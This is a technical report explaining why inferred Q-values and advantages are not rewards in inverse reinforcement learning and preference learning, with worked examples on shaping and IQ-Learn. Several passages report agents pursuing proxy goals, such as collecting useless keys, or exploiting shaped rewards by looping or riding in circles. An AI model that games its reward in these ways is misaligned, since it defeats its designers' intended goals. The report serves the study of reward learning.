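# Mistaking Q-values and advantages for rewards in imitation and preference learning

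## What is the difference between a reward, a Q-value and an advantage?

Inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning are branches of machine learning that try to infer what people want, either from what they do or from which of two pieces of behavior they prefer. Both grew out of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward and a program searches for good behavior, while the inverse problem is to infer the reward from behavior. Many methods for the inverse problem score every action in every situation, and their users tend to call that score a reward. Often it is a Q-value, which includes both the action's immediate reward and the value of what follows, or an advantage, which compares the action's Q-value with the value of the situation.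 Anyone who reads such a score as a reward will conclude that a person wants something for its own sake when she only uses it to get something else.

Suppose a woman takes a key from a drawer, carries it upstairs and opens a chest. A neighbor who watches her can conclude that, standing at the drawer, she preferred taking the key to leaving it, but not that she cares about keys for their own sake. She may collect keys, but more likely she wants what is in the chest. Watching her do the same thing a hundred times in the same house wouldn't tell him which. He would have to see her act in a different situation, such as when somebody has already opened the chest. She would then have a reason to stop for the key only if she wanted the key itself.

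In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built a version of this in software. They trained an agent in mazes of keys and chests, where opening a chest uses up one key and only opened chests earn reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use at most half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode heading for the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only displayed its inventory. The experiment showed what one trained agent learned to pursue, and nobody was inferring a person's wishes from it. But an observer of the training mazes would have faced the same difficulty as the neighbor. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar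 environment, compares a goal that rewards only chests with one that also rewards keys, and notes that the two call for much the same behavior in many layouts. In most layouts with ten keys and three chests, they call for different behavior.

### States, actions and rewards

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning. A *state* s is the situation at one moment, described fully enough that knowing what happened earlier wouldn't help predict what comes next. An *action* a is something the agent can choose to do in a state. The *dynamics* are the rule, possibly a random one, for which state follows each state and action. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, so it completely describes how an agent behaves. The *reward* r(s,a)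 is a single number for what an action is worth at the moment the agent takes it, leaving out everything that follows.

The agent's aim is a large *return*, the sum of its rewards over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and later rewards count more as γ approaches 1.

Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. They also advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning. If a designer also rewards it for taking pieces or holding the center, it may find a way to take pieces and lose the game. Knowledge about how to win, such as the fact that captures usually help, belongs in the program's initial policy or its initial estimate of values.

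### Values, Q-values and advantages

The *value* V(s) of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward. It depends on how the agent will behave later, so strictly every value belongs to some policy; from here on that is the optimal policy unless the text names another. The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

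Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]

Here s' is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. A Q-value is therefore a reward plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to. For an agent that always picks the best action, V(s) is the highest Q-value of any action in s.

In Sutton and Barto's golf example, every stroke has a reward of −1 until the ball is in the hole, whatever the club and wherever the ball lies. A player who only ever putts needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee has a value of −6 under that policy, and a spot on the green has a value of −1. The driver is the right club at the tee only because of the value of the place where the ball lands. Someone who read a good golfer's Q-values as rewards would conclude that the golfer likes using a driver on the tee and dislikes using it on the green.

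Rewards and values can also give different answers about which of two things is better, or by how much. Sutton and Barto describe an agent that moves at random on a small grid, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from one special square, A, gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge, where bumps are likely and the value is −1.3. Any move from another, B, gives a reward of 5 and takes the agent to the interior, where the value is +0.4. By the Bellman equation, the value of A is 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its reward. The value of B is about 5.3, which is more than its reward. The rewards for A and B therefore differ by 5, while their values differ by 3.5.

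The *advantage* of an action is what remains of its Q-value after subtracting the value of the state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes the optimal advantage as a measure of how much an action reduces the expected return compared with acting optimally. The best action in a state has an advantage of exactly zero, and every worse action has a negative one. The advantage therefore rates a decision against the best available action and doesn't measure how good the situation or its outcome is. When the woman is at the chest with the key, opening it may be the best thing that happens to her all day, but its advantage is zero because V already includes the return from opening it. Taking the key from the drawer also had an advantage of zero, and so would the least unpleasant way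 of paying a fine.

### Agents that choose by softmax

If an agent never errs, its choices show an observer which action is best but not by how much. Real agents make mistakes, and most methods in this field assume that these mistakes follow a particular pattern.

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, and Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, both study an agent that receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, on top of its ordinary rewards. In each state the bonus is β times the entropy of the policy, a quantity that is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when it picks evenly among all of them. The *temperature* β sets how much randomness is worth. For a finite set of actions, the best such agent satisfies two equations:

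V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

The sum runs over the actions available in s. These V and Q are the *soft* value and soft Q-value, and the Bellman equation holds for them unchanged. The second equation is the *softmax* choice rule, under which the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their Q-values. An action that is better by β is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and one that is better by 3β is about 20 times as likely. The soft value exceeds the highest Q-value in the state by at most β times the logarithm of the number of actions. As β approaches zero, the soft value approaches the highest Q-value, and the agent becomes the ordinary one that always chooses a best action.

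Soft values also include future randomness bonuses, so a room with five good exits is worth more to this agent than a room with one. The agent therefore steers toward states where it will have options. Haarnoja and colleagues stress this because it distinguishes their agent from one that merely adds noise to each decision as it arises.

The softmax model of choice can be derived by giving the agent a bonus for being unpredictable, though nobody supposes that people earn such a bonus. Economists reached the same formulas by a more natural route, called dynamic discrete choice. Their agent always takes the option that is best at that moment, but the worth of each option includes a private shock, such as a mood or a convenience, that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models coincide when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution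 (a lopsided bell curve) with mean zero and a scale that matches the softmax temperature. The Q-values and choice probabilities are then the same, so no record of behavior can show which model is true. The equivalence gives no reason to think that people's lapses follow this distribution. If a person makes the same mistake every time, an observer who wrongly models her as a softmax chooser will take the mistake for a preference.

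The temperature is written τ in Nachum and colleagues, α in Haarnoja and colleagues, and λ in Kang, who uses β for the discount. In this report, β is always the temperature and γ is always the discount.

### What an observer can read off from choices

Taking the logarithm of the choice rule and multiplying by β gives the relation on which the whole subject rests:

β log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

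An observer who knows β and has enough data can estimate the left side by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. Without β, the observer learns the right side only up to scale. The right side is the soft advantage, which combines the reward with the value of what comes next and the value of the current state. The counts alone do not show how much each contributes. The two value terms have the same form as potential-based shaping, an adjustment to a reward that leaves the best behavior in the same environment unchanged. This is one reason people can mistake an advantage for a reward without noticing a problem.

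Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives a numerical example in which a man's sister has pneumonia. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The man assigns 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and the injection itself is worth nothing to him. We can add a second man who enjoys giving injections, mildly enjoys withholding them, and does not care what happens afterward. Both men choose by softmax with β = 0.2 and no discounting.

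| Person and action | Reward | Expected value of what follows | Q-value | Probability | Soft advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother injects | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 95% | −0.01 |
| Brother holds back | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5% | −0.61 |
| Enthusiast injects | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 95% | −0.01 |
| Enthusiast holds back | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 5% | −0.61 |

The two men behave identically, although they want entirely different things. An observer who labels the last column "reward" describes the enthusiast's reward fairly well, up to a constant, but gets the brother's wrong. Neither man's behavior reveals the constant. If either man gained 5 from being at the bedside whatever he did there, both of his Q-values and his soft value would rise by 5, and his choices would not change.

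An observer can learn somewhat more from longer stretches of behavior. Nachum and colleagues show that when each action leads to exactly one next state, the relation can be summed along any sequence of actions, and the intermediate values cancel. For a complete episode, from a fixed starting state to an end state whose value is zero, the discounted sum of β log π equals the return minus the value of the start. So an observer can use the log-probabilities of two complete episodes from the same start to tell which has the higher return, and by how much, but not where along the way the reward arrived. In the example of the woman with the key, the neighbor could learn that the whole errand was better than staying in bed, but not whether the reward came at the drawer or at the chest.

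### Means and ends

Philosophers have older terms for this distinction, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic value*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the traditional definition of intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Extrinsic value is any other kind. Writers on AI alignment more often use *terminal value* for something wanted for its own sake and *instrumental value* for something wanted for what it leads to.

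Arbital's reference page *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes the distinction in terms very close to the Bellman equation. Terminal value can usually be assessed at a single event, whatever happens later. Instrumental value depends on the event's real or expected future, and the instrumental values of many events have no meaningful sum, because the same good may be counted several times. Rewards are like terminal values in that they can be added, and their sum is the return. Q-values are like instrumental values, since adding up the woman's Q-values would count the contents of the chest once at the drawer, again on the stairs and again at the lock.

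The reward r(s,a) corresponds to terminal value, and the term γE[V(s')] corresponds to instrumental value. The Q-value is their sum, and the advantage is the Q-value minus the state's value, V(s).

Yudkowsky's essay, which predates most of the methods discussed here, is about confusing these quantities. In his formal sketch, outcomes have utilities and actions have expected utilities, which are the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities given the action. Both are real numbers, but he compares treating them as interchangeable to confusing wind speed with temperature. His example is a philosopher who holds that people care only about their own states of mind. When told of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky calls this a "type error", because her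 choice shows that she assigned the action the highest expected utility, but not which outcomes she cared about. An observer makes the same error with soft Q-values when he takes a high score for fetching a key as evidence of a fondness for keys.

The essay also explains why new information affects the two kinds of value differently. A person who wants chocolate puts his car keys in his pocket, then takes them out when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's stock. He still wants chocolate, but he no longer believes the drive would get him any. Yudkowsky argues that instrumental value comes from the probabilities that link actions to consequences, so it changes when beliefs about those links change. If penicillin stopped working, the brother would no longer want to use it, but the enthusiast still would. Similarly, a Q-value depends on the dynamics of the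 decision process, while a reward, on this definition, need not.

The correspondence is loose in several places. A reward function is a model of someone's ends, and whoever writes it decides what to include. Sutton and Barto mention researchers who rewarded a walking robot at every time step for moving forward, though its owner presumably wanted it to arrive somewhere. Moving forward was then terminal in the robot's training but instrumental for everyone else. One action can also have both reward and instrumental worth. Breakfast is pleasant and gets a person through the morning; both are reasons to eat it, and its Q-value includes both. The two can also conflict, as in Yudkowsky's example of a sister whose rescue would somehow destroy the Earth. Her brother would refuse to save her but would still value her life for its own sake. In a decision process, saving her would earn a large positive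 reward and lead to a state of enormous negative value. Finally, Yudkowsky's utilities attach to whole outcomes while r(s,a) attaches to single actions, so anyone who models a person this way has to decide when a good thing counts as having happened.

Observers work from two kinds of data, demonstrations and preference pairs. Demonstrations are records of someone acting. In Kang's formulation, each entry lists a state, the action taken and the next state, but no reward. A preference pair, in the form Knox and colleagues use, consists of two short segments of behavior, also without rewards, and a label for which one a judge preferred.

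## What happens when a Q-value or an advantage is used as the reward?

Within any one state, Q-values and advantages both rank the actions correctly, so either can be used to choose the next action. Mistaking them for rewards matters when they are given to a reinforcement learning program as its reward. The program tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, but each Q-value already includes future rewards, so adding Q-values counts the same rewards several times. Adding advantages is safe under some conditions but not others.

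### The key and the chest in numbers

We can illustrate this by adding invented numbers to the example of the woman with the key. At the start, she can either take the key for a reward of −1, because fetching it is a nuisance, or leave for a reward of 0, which ends the episode. Once she has the key, she can open the chest for a reward of 4 or leave for a reward of 0, and either action ends the episode. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and she chooses by softmax with a temperature of β = 1.

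The calculation runs backward from the chest:

V(key held) = ln(e⁴ + e⁰) = 4.018

Q(take) = −1 + 4.018 = 3.018

V(start) = ln(e^3.018 + e⁰) = 3.066

A(take) = 3.018 − 3.066 = −0.048

A(leave at start) = 0 − 3.066 = −3.066

The value of holding the key is slightly more than 4 because soft values include the bonus for random choice.

| State and action | Reward | Q-value | Advantage | Probability |
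|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: take the key | −1 | 3.018 | −0.048 | 95.3% |
| Start: leave | 0 | 0 | −3.066 | 4.7% |
| Key held: open the chest | 4 | 4 | −0.018 | 98.2% |
| Key held: leave | 0 | 0 | −4.018 | 1.8% |

Taking the key is the only thing here that the woman dislikes, yet its Q-value is +3.018, about three quarters of the Q-value for opening the chest. The advantages don't reflect her likes and dislikes any better. Taking the key has almost as high an advantage as opening the chest, and leaving, which she doesn't mind, has the two lowest advantages in the table.

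Now suppose the chest is gone and the episode ends as soon as she takes the key. The true reward is −1 for taking the key and 0 for leaving, so she should leave, and a softmax agent would do so 73% of the time. An agent with the old Q-values as its reward compares 3.018 for taking the key with 0 for leaving, and takes it. With the old advantages as its reward, it compares −0.048 with −3.066 and also takes the key. The gap is 3.018 in both cases, as it was when the chest was there, so a softmax agent would take the useless key 95.3% of the time.

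Neither the Q-value nor the advantage works as a reward in the changed house. In the original house, the advantage works, but the Q-value may not. This follows from a theorem about which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy the same.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked when a modified reward function keeps the same optimal policy. An agent rewarded only at the goal has little to guide it early on, so engineers add extra rewards for progress. The question arose in practice because the agent sometimes learns to collect these extra rewards instead of reaching the goal.

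Klassen's (2016) course slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give the example of a bicycle on a row of positions leading to a goal worth 100. Each move that doesn't reach the goal has a reward of −1. If the engineer adds 3 for each move toward the goal and nothing for moves away from it, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The bicycle then gains 1 from every round trip and does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. The slides quote a similar result from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded their agent for driving toward the goal without penalizing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

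The remedy is to charge as much for moving away as one pays for moving closer. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s':

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

In Klassen's version, the positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3, so a round trip has a total reward of -2, the same as without these additions.

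To see why this works for any potential, add up the discounted shaping terms along an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))]

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses like a telescope:

shaped return = true return + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

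If the end state has a potential of zero, the shaped return is the true return minus Φ(s₀). The agent cannot choose where it starts, so shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every course of action and leaves their order unchanged. In an episode that never ends, the last term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The result also holds when the dynamics are random, because the identity holds along every path and therefore for the average over paths. The same argument applies from any starting state, so the best action in every state stays the same.

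The potential must be zero at the end, because an agent that could choose between an exit with a potential of 9 and one with a potential of 0 would earn 9 just for choosing the first. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) therefore include this condition in their definition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The potential must also depend only on the state. If it depended on the action too, the sum would leave −Φ(s₀,a₀), which varies with the first action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method that turned arbitrary bonuses into potentials that vary with the action, and a 2022 paper that showed this conversion can change the optimal policy.

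Klassen's slides prove the theorem in another way that also gives the new values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the original reward produces the Bellman equation for the shaped one. Shaping therefore lowers every Q-value in a state, and the value of the state, by the same Φ(s). The course notes *Reward Shaping* conclude that the advantage function, which is the difference between the two, is unchanged. Shaping also preserves how far a policy falls short of the optimum, so a policy that is 0.1 short under one reward is 0.1 short under the other. Kang proves the soft version, in which all the choice probabilities stay the same because adding a constant to every Q-value in a state does not change the softmax.

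Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, the only other safe change is to multiply the reward by a positive number. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, restates the condition: if an added reward is not a difference of potentials, then some dynamics and some original reward exist for which no policy that is optimal after the change was optimal before it. The addition may still be harmless in a particular environment.

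### Why the advantage keeps the best behavior and the Q-value may not

When each action leads to one definite next state, the advantage is

A(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s') − V(s)

When the next state is deterministic, the advantage is the true reward shaped by the potential Φ = V. V is zero at the end of an episode, so the advantage has the same optimal policies as the true reward in the environment it came from. If the next state is random, the advantage contains the average of V(s') rather than V(s') itself, which does not change expected returns.

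The Q-value is r(s,a) + γV(s'). It includes the payment for the state ahead but lacks the charge for the state behind, so the terms no longer cancel. The three courses of action open to the woman in the original house show the difference:

| Course of action | True return | Sum of advantages | Sum of Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key and open the chest | 3 | −0.066 | 7.018 |
| Leave at once | 0 | −3.066 | 0 |
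| Take the key, then leave with it | −1 | −4.066 | 3.018 |

Each sum of advantages is the true return minus 3.066, the value of the start. The Q-values rank the best course first but reverse the other two, since fetching a key for no purpose scores better than going home. A softmax agent with Q-values as its reward and the randomness bonus in place would leave at the start about once in 1,100 visits, whereas the woman leaves about once in 21.

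Using Q-values as rewards can change which route is best. Suppose an agent gets no randomness bonus and chooses between a direct route with a reward of 5 and a two-step route with rewards of 0 and then 4. The direct route is better by 1, and its Q-value is 5. On the other route, the first step has a Q-value of 0 + 4 = 4 and the second has a Q-value of 4, for a total of 8, so an agent that treats Q-values as rewards takes the worse route. The advantages are 0 for the direct route and −1 and 0 for the two steps of the other, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards still takes the direct route.

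The total of 8 counts the final 4 twice. Without discounting, a reward that came later would be counted even more times, which favors roundabout ways of getting a reward. This distortion doesn't always change the decision. In golf, every stroke has a reward of -1. If every ball landed where the player aimed it, counting the later strokes several times would only make long rounds look even worse, so the round with the fewest strokes would still be best.

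Skalse and colleagues give an exact test of whether a substitute reward keeps the optimal policies of a single given environment. The substitute passes if every state can be assigned a number Ψ(s) such that, for every action, the substitute reward plus γ times the average Ψ of the next state is at most Ψ(s), with equality only for the truly optimal actions and for all of them. (Ψ is then the substitute's value function.) Ordinary advantages pass with Ψ = 0 everywhere, since the best action in each state has an advantage of zero and the others are negative. The Q-values of the two routes fail. The halfway point has only one action, so its Ψ must be 4, which makes the total for the roundabout first step 4 + 4 = 8. The start's Ψ would then have to be at least 8 because of that step, but exactly 5 because the direct route is optimal.

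Knox and colleagues prove the result for ordinary advantages by a similar argument that does not use potentials. No policy can earn more than zero in total, and a policy earns zero only by taking a best action every time. Since the future is worth zero wherever the agent goes, the discount has no effect on the optimal policy, and an agent that looks one step ahead does as well as one that plans to the end. Ng and colleagues had singled out V as an especially good potential because it leaves little to learn. In 100 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, needed less experience with advantages as the reward than with the true reward. They also note that this is wasteful, because anyone who has the exact advantages can take the action with the highest one.

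Q-values do worst as rewards when the agent can loop. Suppose the woman can put the key back in the drawer for a reward of 0, and leave out the randomness bonus again. Holding the key is worth 4 and standing at the drawer is worth 3, so taking the key has a Q-value of −1 + 4 = 3 and putting it back has a Q-value of 0 + 3 = 3. An agent with these as rewards collects 6 for every round trip, without limit, whereas opening the chest gives 4 once and ends the game. Even with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and the Q-values recalculated, looping forever is worth about 25, compared with about 6 for taking the key and opening the chest. As in the bicycle example, the agent is rewarded for every approach and not penalized for going back.

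The advantages of the same two moves are 0 and −1, and their sum is the total true reward for the round trip, because potentials cancel around a loop. Exact advantages are never positive, so no loop can have a positive total. However, advantages estimated from data can be slightly too high in places, and that may be enough to make a loop's total positive.

The Q-value is a worse substitute for the reward than the soft advantage, even though it contains more information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete table of Q-values, together with the dynamics and the discount, determines the average reward of every action. In the example, subtracting the value of holding the key, 4.018, from the Q-value of taking it, 3.018, recovers the reward of −1. The choice probabilities, and therefore the soft advantages, determine the reward only up to shaping.

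### Why changed dynamics break both

With the advantage as its reward, the agent went after a useless key once the chest was gone, even though an advantage is a shaped reward and the shaping theorem holds for any dynamics.

The theorem assumes that the shaping term uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches. In the changed house, taking the key leads straight to the end state, whose potential is zero. Recomputing the shaping term would give taking the key a score of −1 + 0 − 3.066 = −4.066, worse than the −3.066 for leaving, so the agent would leave. But an advantage is one fixed number for each state and action, so the advantage of taking the key still includes 4.018 for the state that action used to lead to.

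Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a shaped reward that depends only on state and action is no longer a shaped version of the true reward once the environment changes so that the action leads to a different state. They call the advantage a valid reward but a "heavily entangled" one, because it measures each action against what the optimal policy for the training environment would do. When they tested learned rewards in altered environments, rewards of this kind often did little more than encourage the agent to mimic the original expert.

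Advantages can still work as rewards after some changes to the world. Suppose the chest is gone but taking the key doesn't end the episode, so the woman still has to leave with the key as a separate step. One option has disappeared, but every remaining action leads where it always did. The advantages sum to −4.066 for taking the key and then leaving, and −3.066 for leaving at once. The difference is exactly the nuisance of fetching the key, so an agent that adds up advantages goes home. An agent that greedily takes the action with the highest old advantage in each state still fetches the key, so the extra planning that was wasteful in the original house is useful here. Using Q-values as rewards fails even in this case, giving 3.018 for fetching the useless key and leaving, and 0 for leaving at once.

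So an advantage used as a reward can still work when some actions are removed, but it may fail when an action starts to lead to a different state. This is a serious limitation because people often learn a reward in one environment to use it in another. For example, an engineer may learn a reward in a simulator and use it on a physical robot whose joints have more friction, so that nearly every action leads to a slightly different state.

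Learning a reward for each combination of state, action and next state may not be enough to give a program the right rewards after the world changes, because data from the old world may leave these rewards undetermined. Suppose an action has a true reward of 0 and leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. A learned reward of +10 for ending up in the first room and −10 for the second also averages 0, so it explains the old behavior just as well. If the action later leads to the first room three times out of four, the average becomes +5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose consequences have changed, one can choose any average in the new environment and find a reward that produces it while fitting the old environment perfectly. Their result applies to any data that can be computed from Q-values, including the choices of an optimal or a softmax agent. It requires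 rewards that can vary with the next state. If rewards depend only on the state and action, this ambiguity disappears, but the ambiguity about shaping remains.

### What changes when the agent gets no bonus for randomness

The soft advantage equals β log π(a|s), so using it as a reward gives a new agent more reward for actions the demonstrator was more likely to take in the same state. The new agent may or may not also receive the entropy bonus that the softmax model assumes.

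If it does, with the same β, the best it can do is to copy the demonstrator's probabilities exactly. To check this, suppose that every state is worth zero under the new reward. The Q-values are then just β log π(a|s), and the soft value of a state is

V(s) = β log Σ exp(log π(a|s)) = β log Σ π(a|s) = β log 1 = 0

The assumption is therefore consistent, and the softmax of these Q-values is π. The discount has no effect because there is no future value to discount.

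*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) builds a training method on this fact. The method clones the demonstrator's behavior, derives a reward for which the cloned policy is optimal, and uses that reward to improve the policy through further interaction with the environment. The reward is the log of the ratio of the cloned policy to a prior policy, and a penalty for departing from the prior replaces the entropy bonus. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to harder tasks and larger models, and again justifies the reward as a shaped version of the true one.

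Without the bonus, the agent maximizes only the sum of β log π(a|s). If there is no discounting and the dynamics are deterministic, that sum is β times the log probability of the whole action sequence, so the optimum is the single most probable sequence. This is harmless in the key-and-chest example, where the woman takes the key and opens the chest with probability 93.6% and the agent does so every time.

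Using an advantage as the reward is more harmful when behavior is varied. Suppose a man stays at home one day in ten and otherwise goes for a walk with four forks, where he is equally likely to go left or right at each. Each of the sixteen possible walks then has a probability of 0.9/16, or 5.6%. With β = 1, each choice scores the natural log of its probability, so staying at home scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. Any particular walk scores −0.11 for going out and −0.69 at each fork, or −2.88 in total. An agent that maximizes the total score will therefore always stay at home, even though the man goes out on 90% of days.

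Every action that the man was not certain to take has a negative score, so each further uncertain decision lowers the total, which favors short sequences. The entropy bonus offsets this. At a fork with two equally likely paths, the score is -0.69 and the bonus is 0.69. In general, for an agent that follows π, the score and the bonus sum to zero on average in every state, however long the sequence is. A smaller bonus offsets only part of the negative score. At half the original temperature, the agent would choose whole sequences in proportion to the squares of their original probabilities, and would stay at home about 16% of the time. For the same reason, using log-probabilities as the reward can push a language model toward very short texts.

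Whether staying at home is a mistake depends on what the softmax model represents. The shaping theorem implies that an agent without the bonus behaves the same under the soft advantage as under the true reward. If the model is taken literally, staying at home has 0.58 more reward than any single walk, and the man goes out because he has sixteen walks to choose from. In the economists' version, he goes out because one of the sixteen usually suits his mood, and an agent that ignores moods leaves out part of what made walking worthwhile. But if he doesn't care which way he turns, the observer has split one pleasant walk into sixteen unlikely ones, and the penalty for going out comes from how finely she recorded his route.

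Using Q-values as rewards causes the opposite error here. If staying at home has a reward of 0 and going out a reward of −0.58, with no other rewards, the soft Q-values along any walk are 2.20, 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0. They sum to about 6.4, compared with 0 for staying in, so an agent that maximizes their sum always goes out. Each Q-value already includes the value of the variety still to come, so adding them counts the same variety repeatedly.

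| Score used as the reward | Same environment | Changed dynamics | Entropy bonus dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | May change the best policy; can favor roundabout routes and endless loops | Keeps the value of what each action used to lead to | Still counts later rewards repeatedly; long sequences gain when Q-values are positive |
| Advantage | Keeps the optimal policies; with the matching bonus, the soft advantage also keeps the choice probabilities | Can fail when an action leads somewhere new; survives the mere removal of options | The soft advantage favors the single most probable sequence, if there is no chance or discounting, and short sequences gain |

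## What does inverse soft-Q learning recover from demonstrations?

Inverse soft-Q learning fits Q-values to demonstrations, then computes a policy and a reward from those Q-values. It gets the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) introduced the main example, a method of the same name. The subtraction is sound, but many sets of Q-values fit the same demonstrations, and they give different rewards.

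### One function instead of two

IQ-Learn starts from an older formulation, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does better than any other policy:

max over r, min over π: E_dem[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

E_dem is an average over the states and actions the demonstrator visits, and E_π is the same average for a learner with policy π. Both discount later visits by γ. H(π) is the learner's entropy bonus, with the temperature β set to 1. The regularizer ψ(r) is a penalty, such as the mean square of the reward, that keeps the reward from growing without limit. The learner's reward and bonus have minus signs, so the policy that minimizes the expression does best under the proposed reward.

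Solving this directly is slow because each change to the reward requires another run of reinforcement learning to find the best policy. Adversarial methods, such as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), train the reward and the policy against each other, which is often unstable.

Garg and colleagues remove one of the two unknowns. The best policy for any reward is the softmax of its soft Q-values, and the Bellman equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

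r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

This rearrangement is the *inverse soft Bellman operator*. Each Q-function gives exactly one reward, and each reward comes from exactly one Q-function, so the program can search over Q-functions instead of rewards. Along the learner's episodes, the values cancel as shaping potentials do, which reduces the learner's whole return and bonus to the value of the starting state:

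J(Q) = E_dem[r_Q(s,a)] − (1−γ)E[V(s₀)] − ψ(r_Q)

The factor 1−γ appears because the weights on the visits add up to one. The formula has no separate policy because the policy is now the softmax π_Q(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The objective is concave in Q, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. This guarantee can fail when a neural network represents Q, because the objective need not be concave in the network's weights. With continuous actions, the algorithm cannot compute V exactly, so it trains a second network to approximate the softmax policy.

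IQ-Learn imitates well. From one demonstration of a simulated humanoid robot running, it reached an average return of 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL.

### Getting a reward out of the network

The trained network outputs Q-values, which are all the softmax policy uses to choose actions. Computing a reward from them requires applying the inverse soft Bellman operator, which also takes the next state, either from a recorded transition or from a model of the dynamics. An engineer who uses the network's output directly as a reward will count later rewards several times.

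In practice, Garg and colleagues compute a reward for each transition, Q(s,a) − γV(s'), from the next state that actually occurred. Its average over possible next states is r_Q(s,a), but a single value can be misleading when the outcome involves chance. In the example of the man whose sister has pneumonia, injecting her with penicillin has a Q-value of 0.9, her survival has a value of 1 and her death a value of 0. The transition reward for the injection is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if she lives and 0.9 − 0 = +0.9 if she dies. The average is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, the correct reward for the injection. But someone who looked only at the transition where she died would wrongly conclude that the man found that transition rewarding.

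### Why the demonstrations leave the reward open

The operator returns the demonstrator's reward if the Q-values are hers. In his lecture note, Kang examines whether IQ-Learn's objective can find those Q-values, starting with the objective without its penalty. The values also telescope along the demonstrator's own path, so the average of V(s) − γV(s') over her visits equals (1−γ)E[V(s₀)]. Substituting this into the objective gives

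E_dem[Q(s,a) − γV(s')] − E_dem[V(s) − γV(s')] = E_dem[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_dem[log π_Q(a|s)]

The result is the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions, which behavioral cloning maximizes. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this connection to treat supervised fine-tuning of language models as inverse reinforcement learning. The likelihood depends only on the differences between Q-values in the same state.

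Adding an arbitrary number c(s) to every Q-value in state s raises V(s) by the same amount. The policy and the likelihood stay the same, but the derived reward changes:

new r_Q(s,a) = old r_Q(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')]

This is potential-based shaping with the potential −c, so more demonstrations from the same environment won't help to choose among these rewards.

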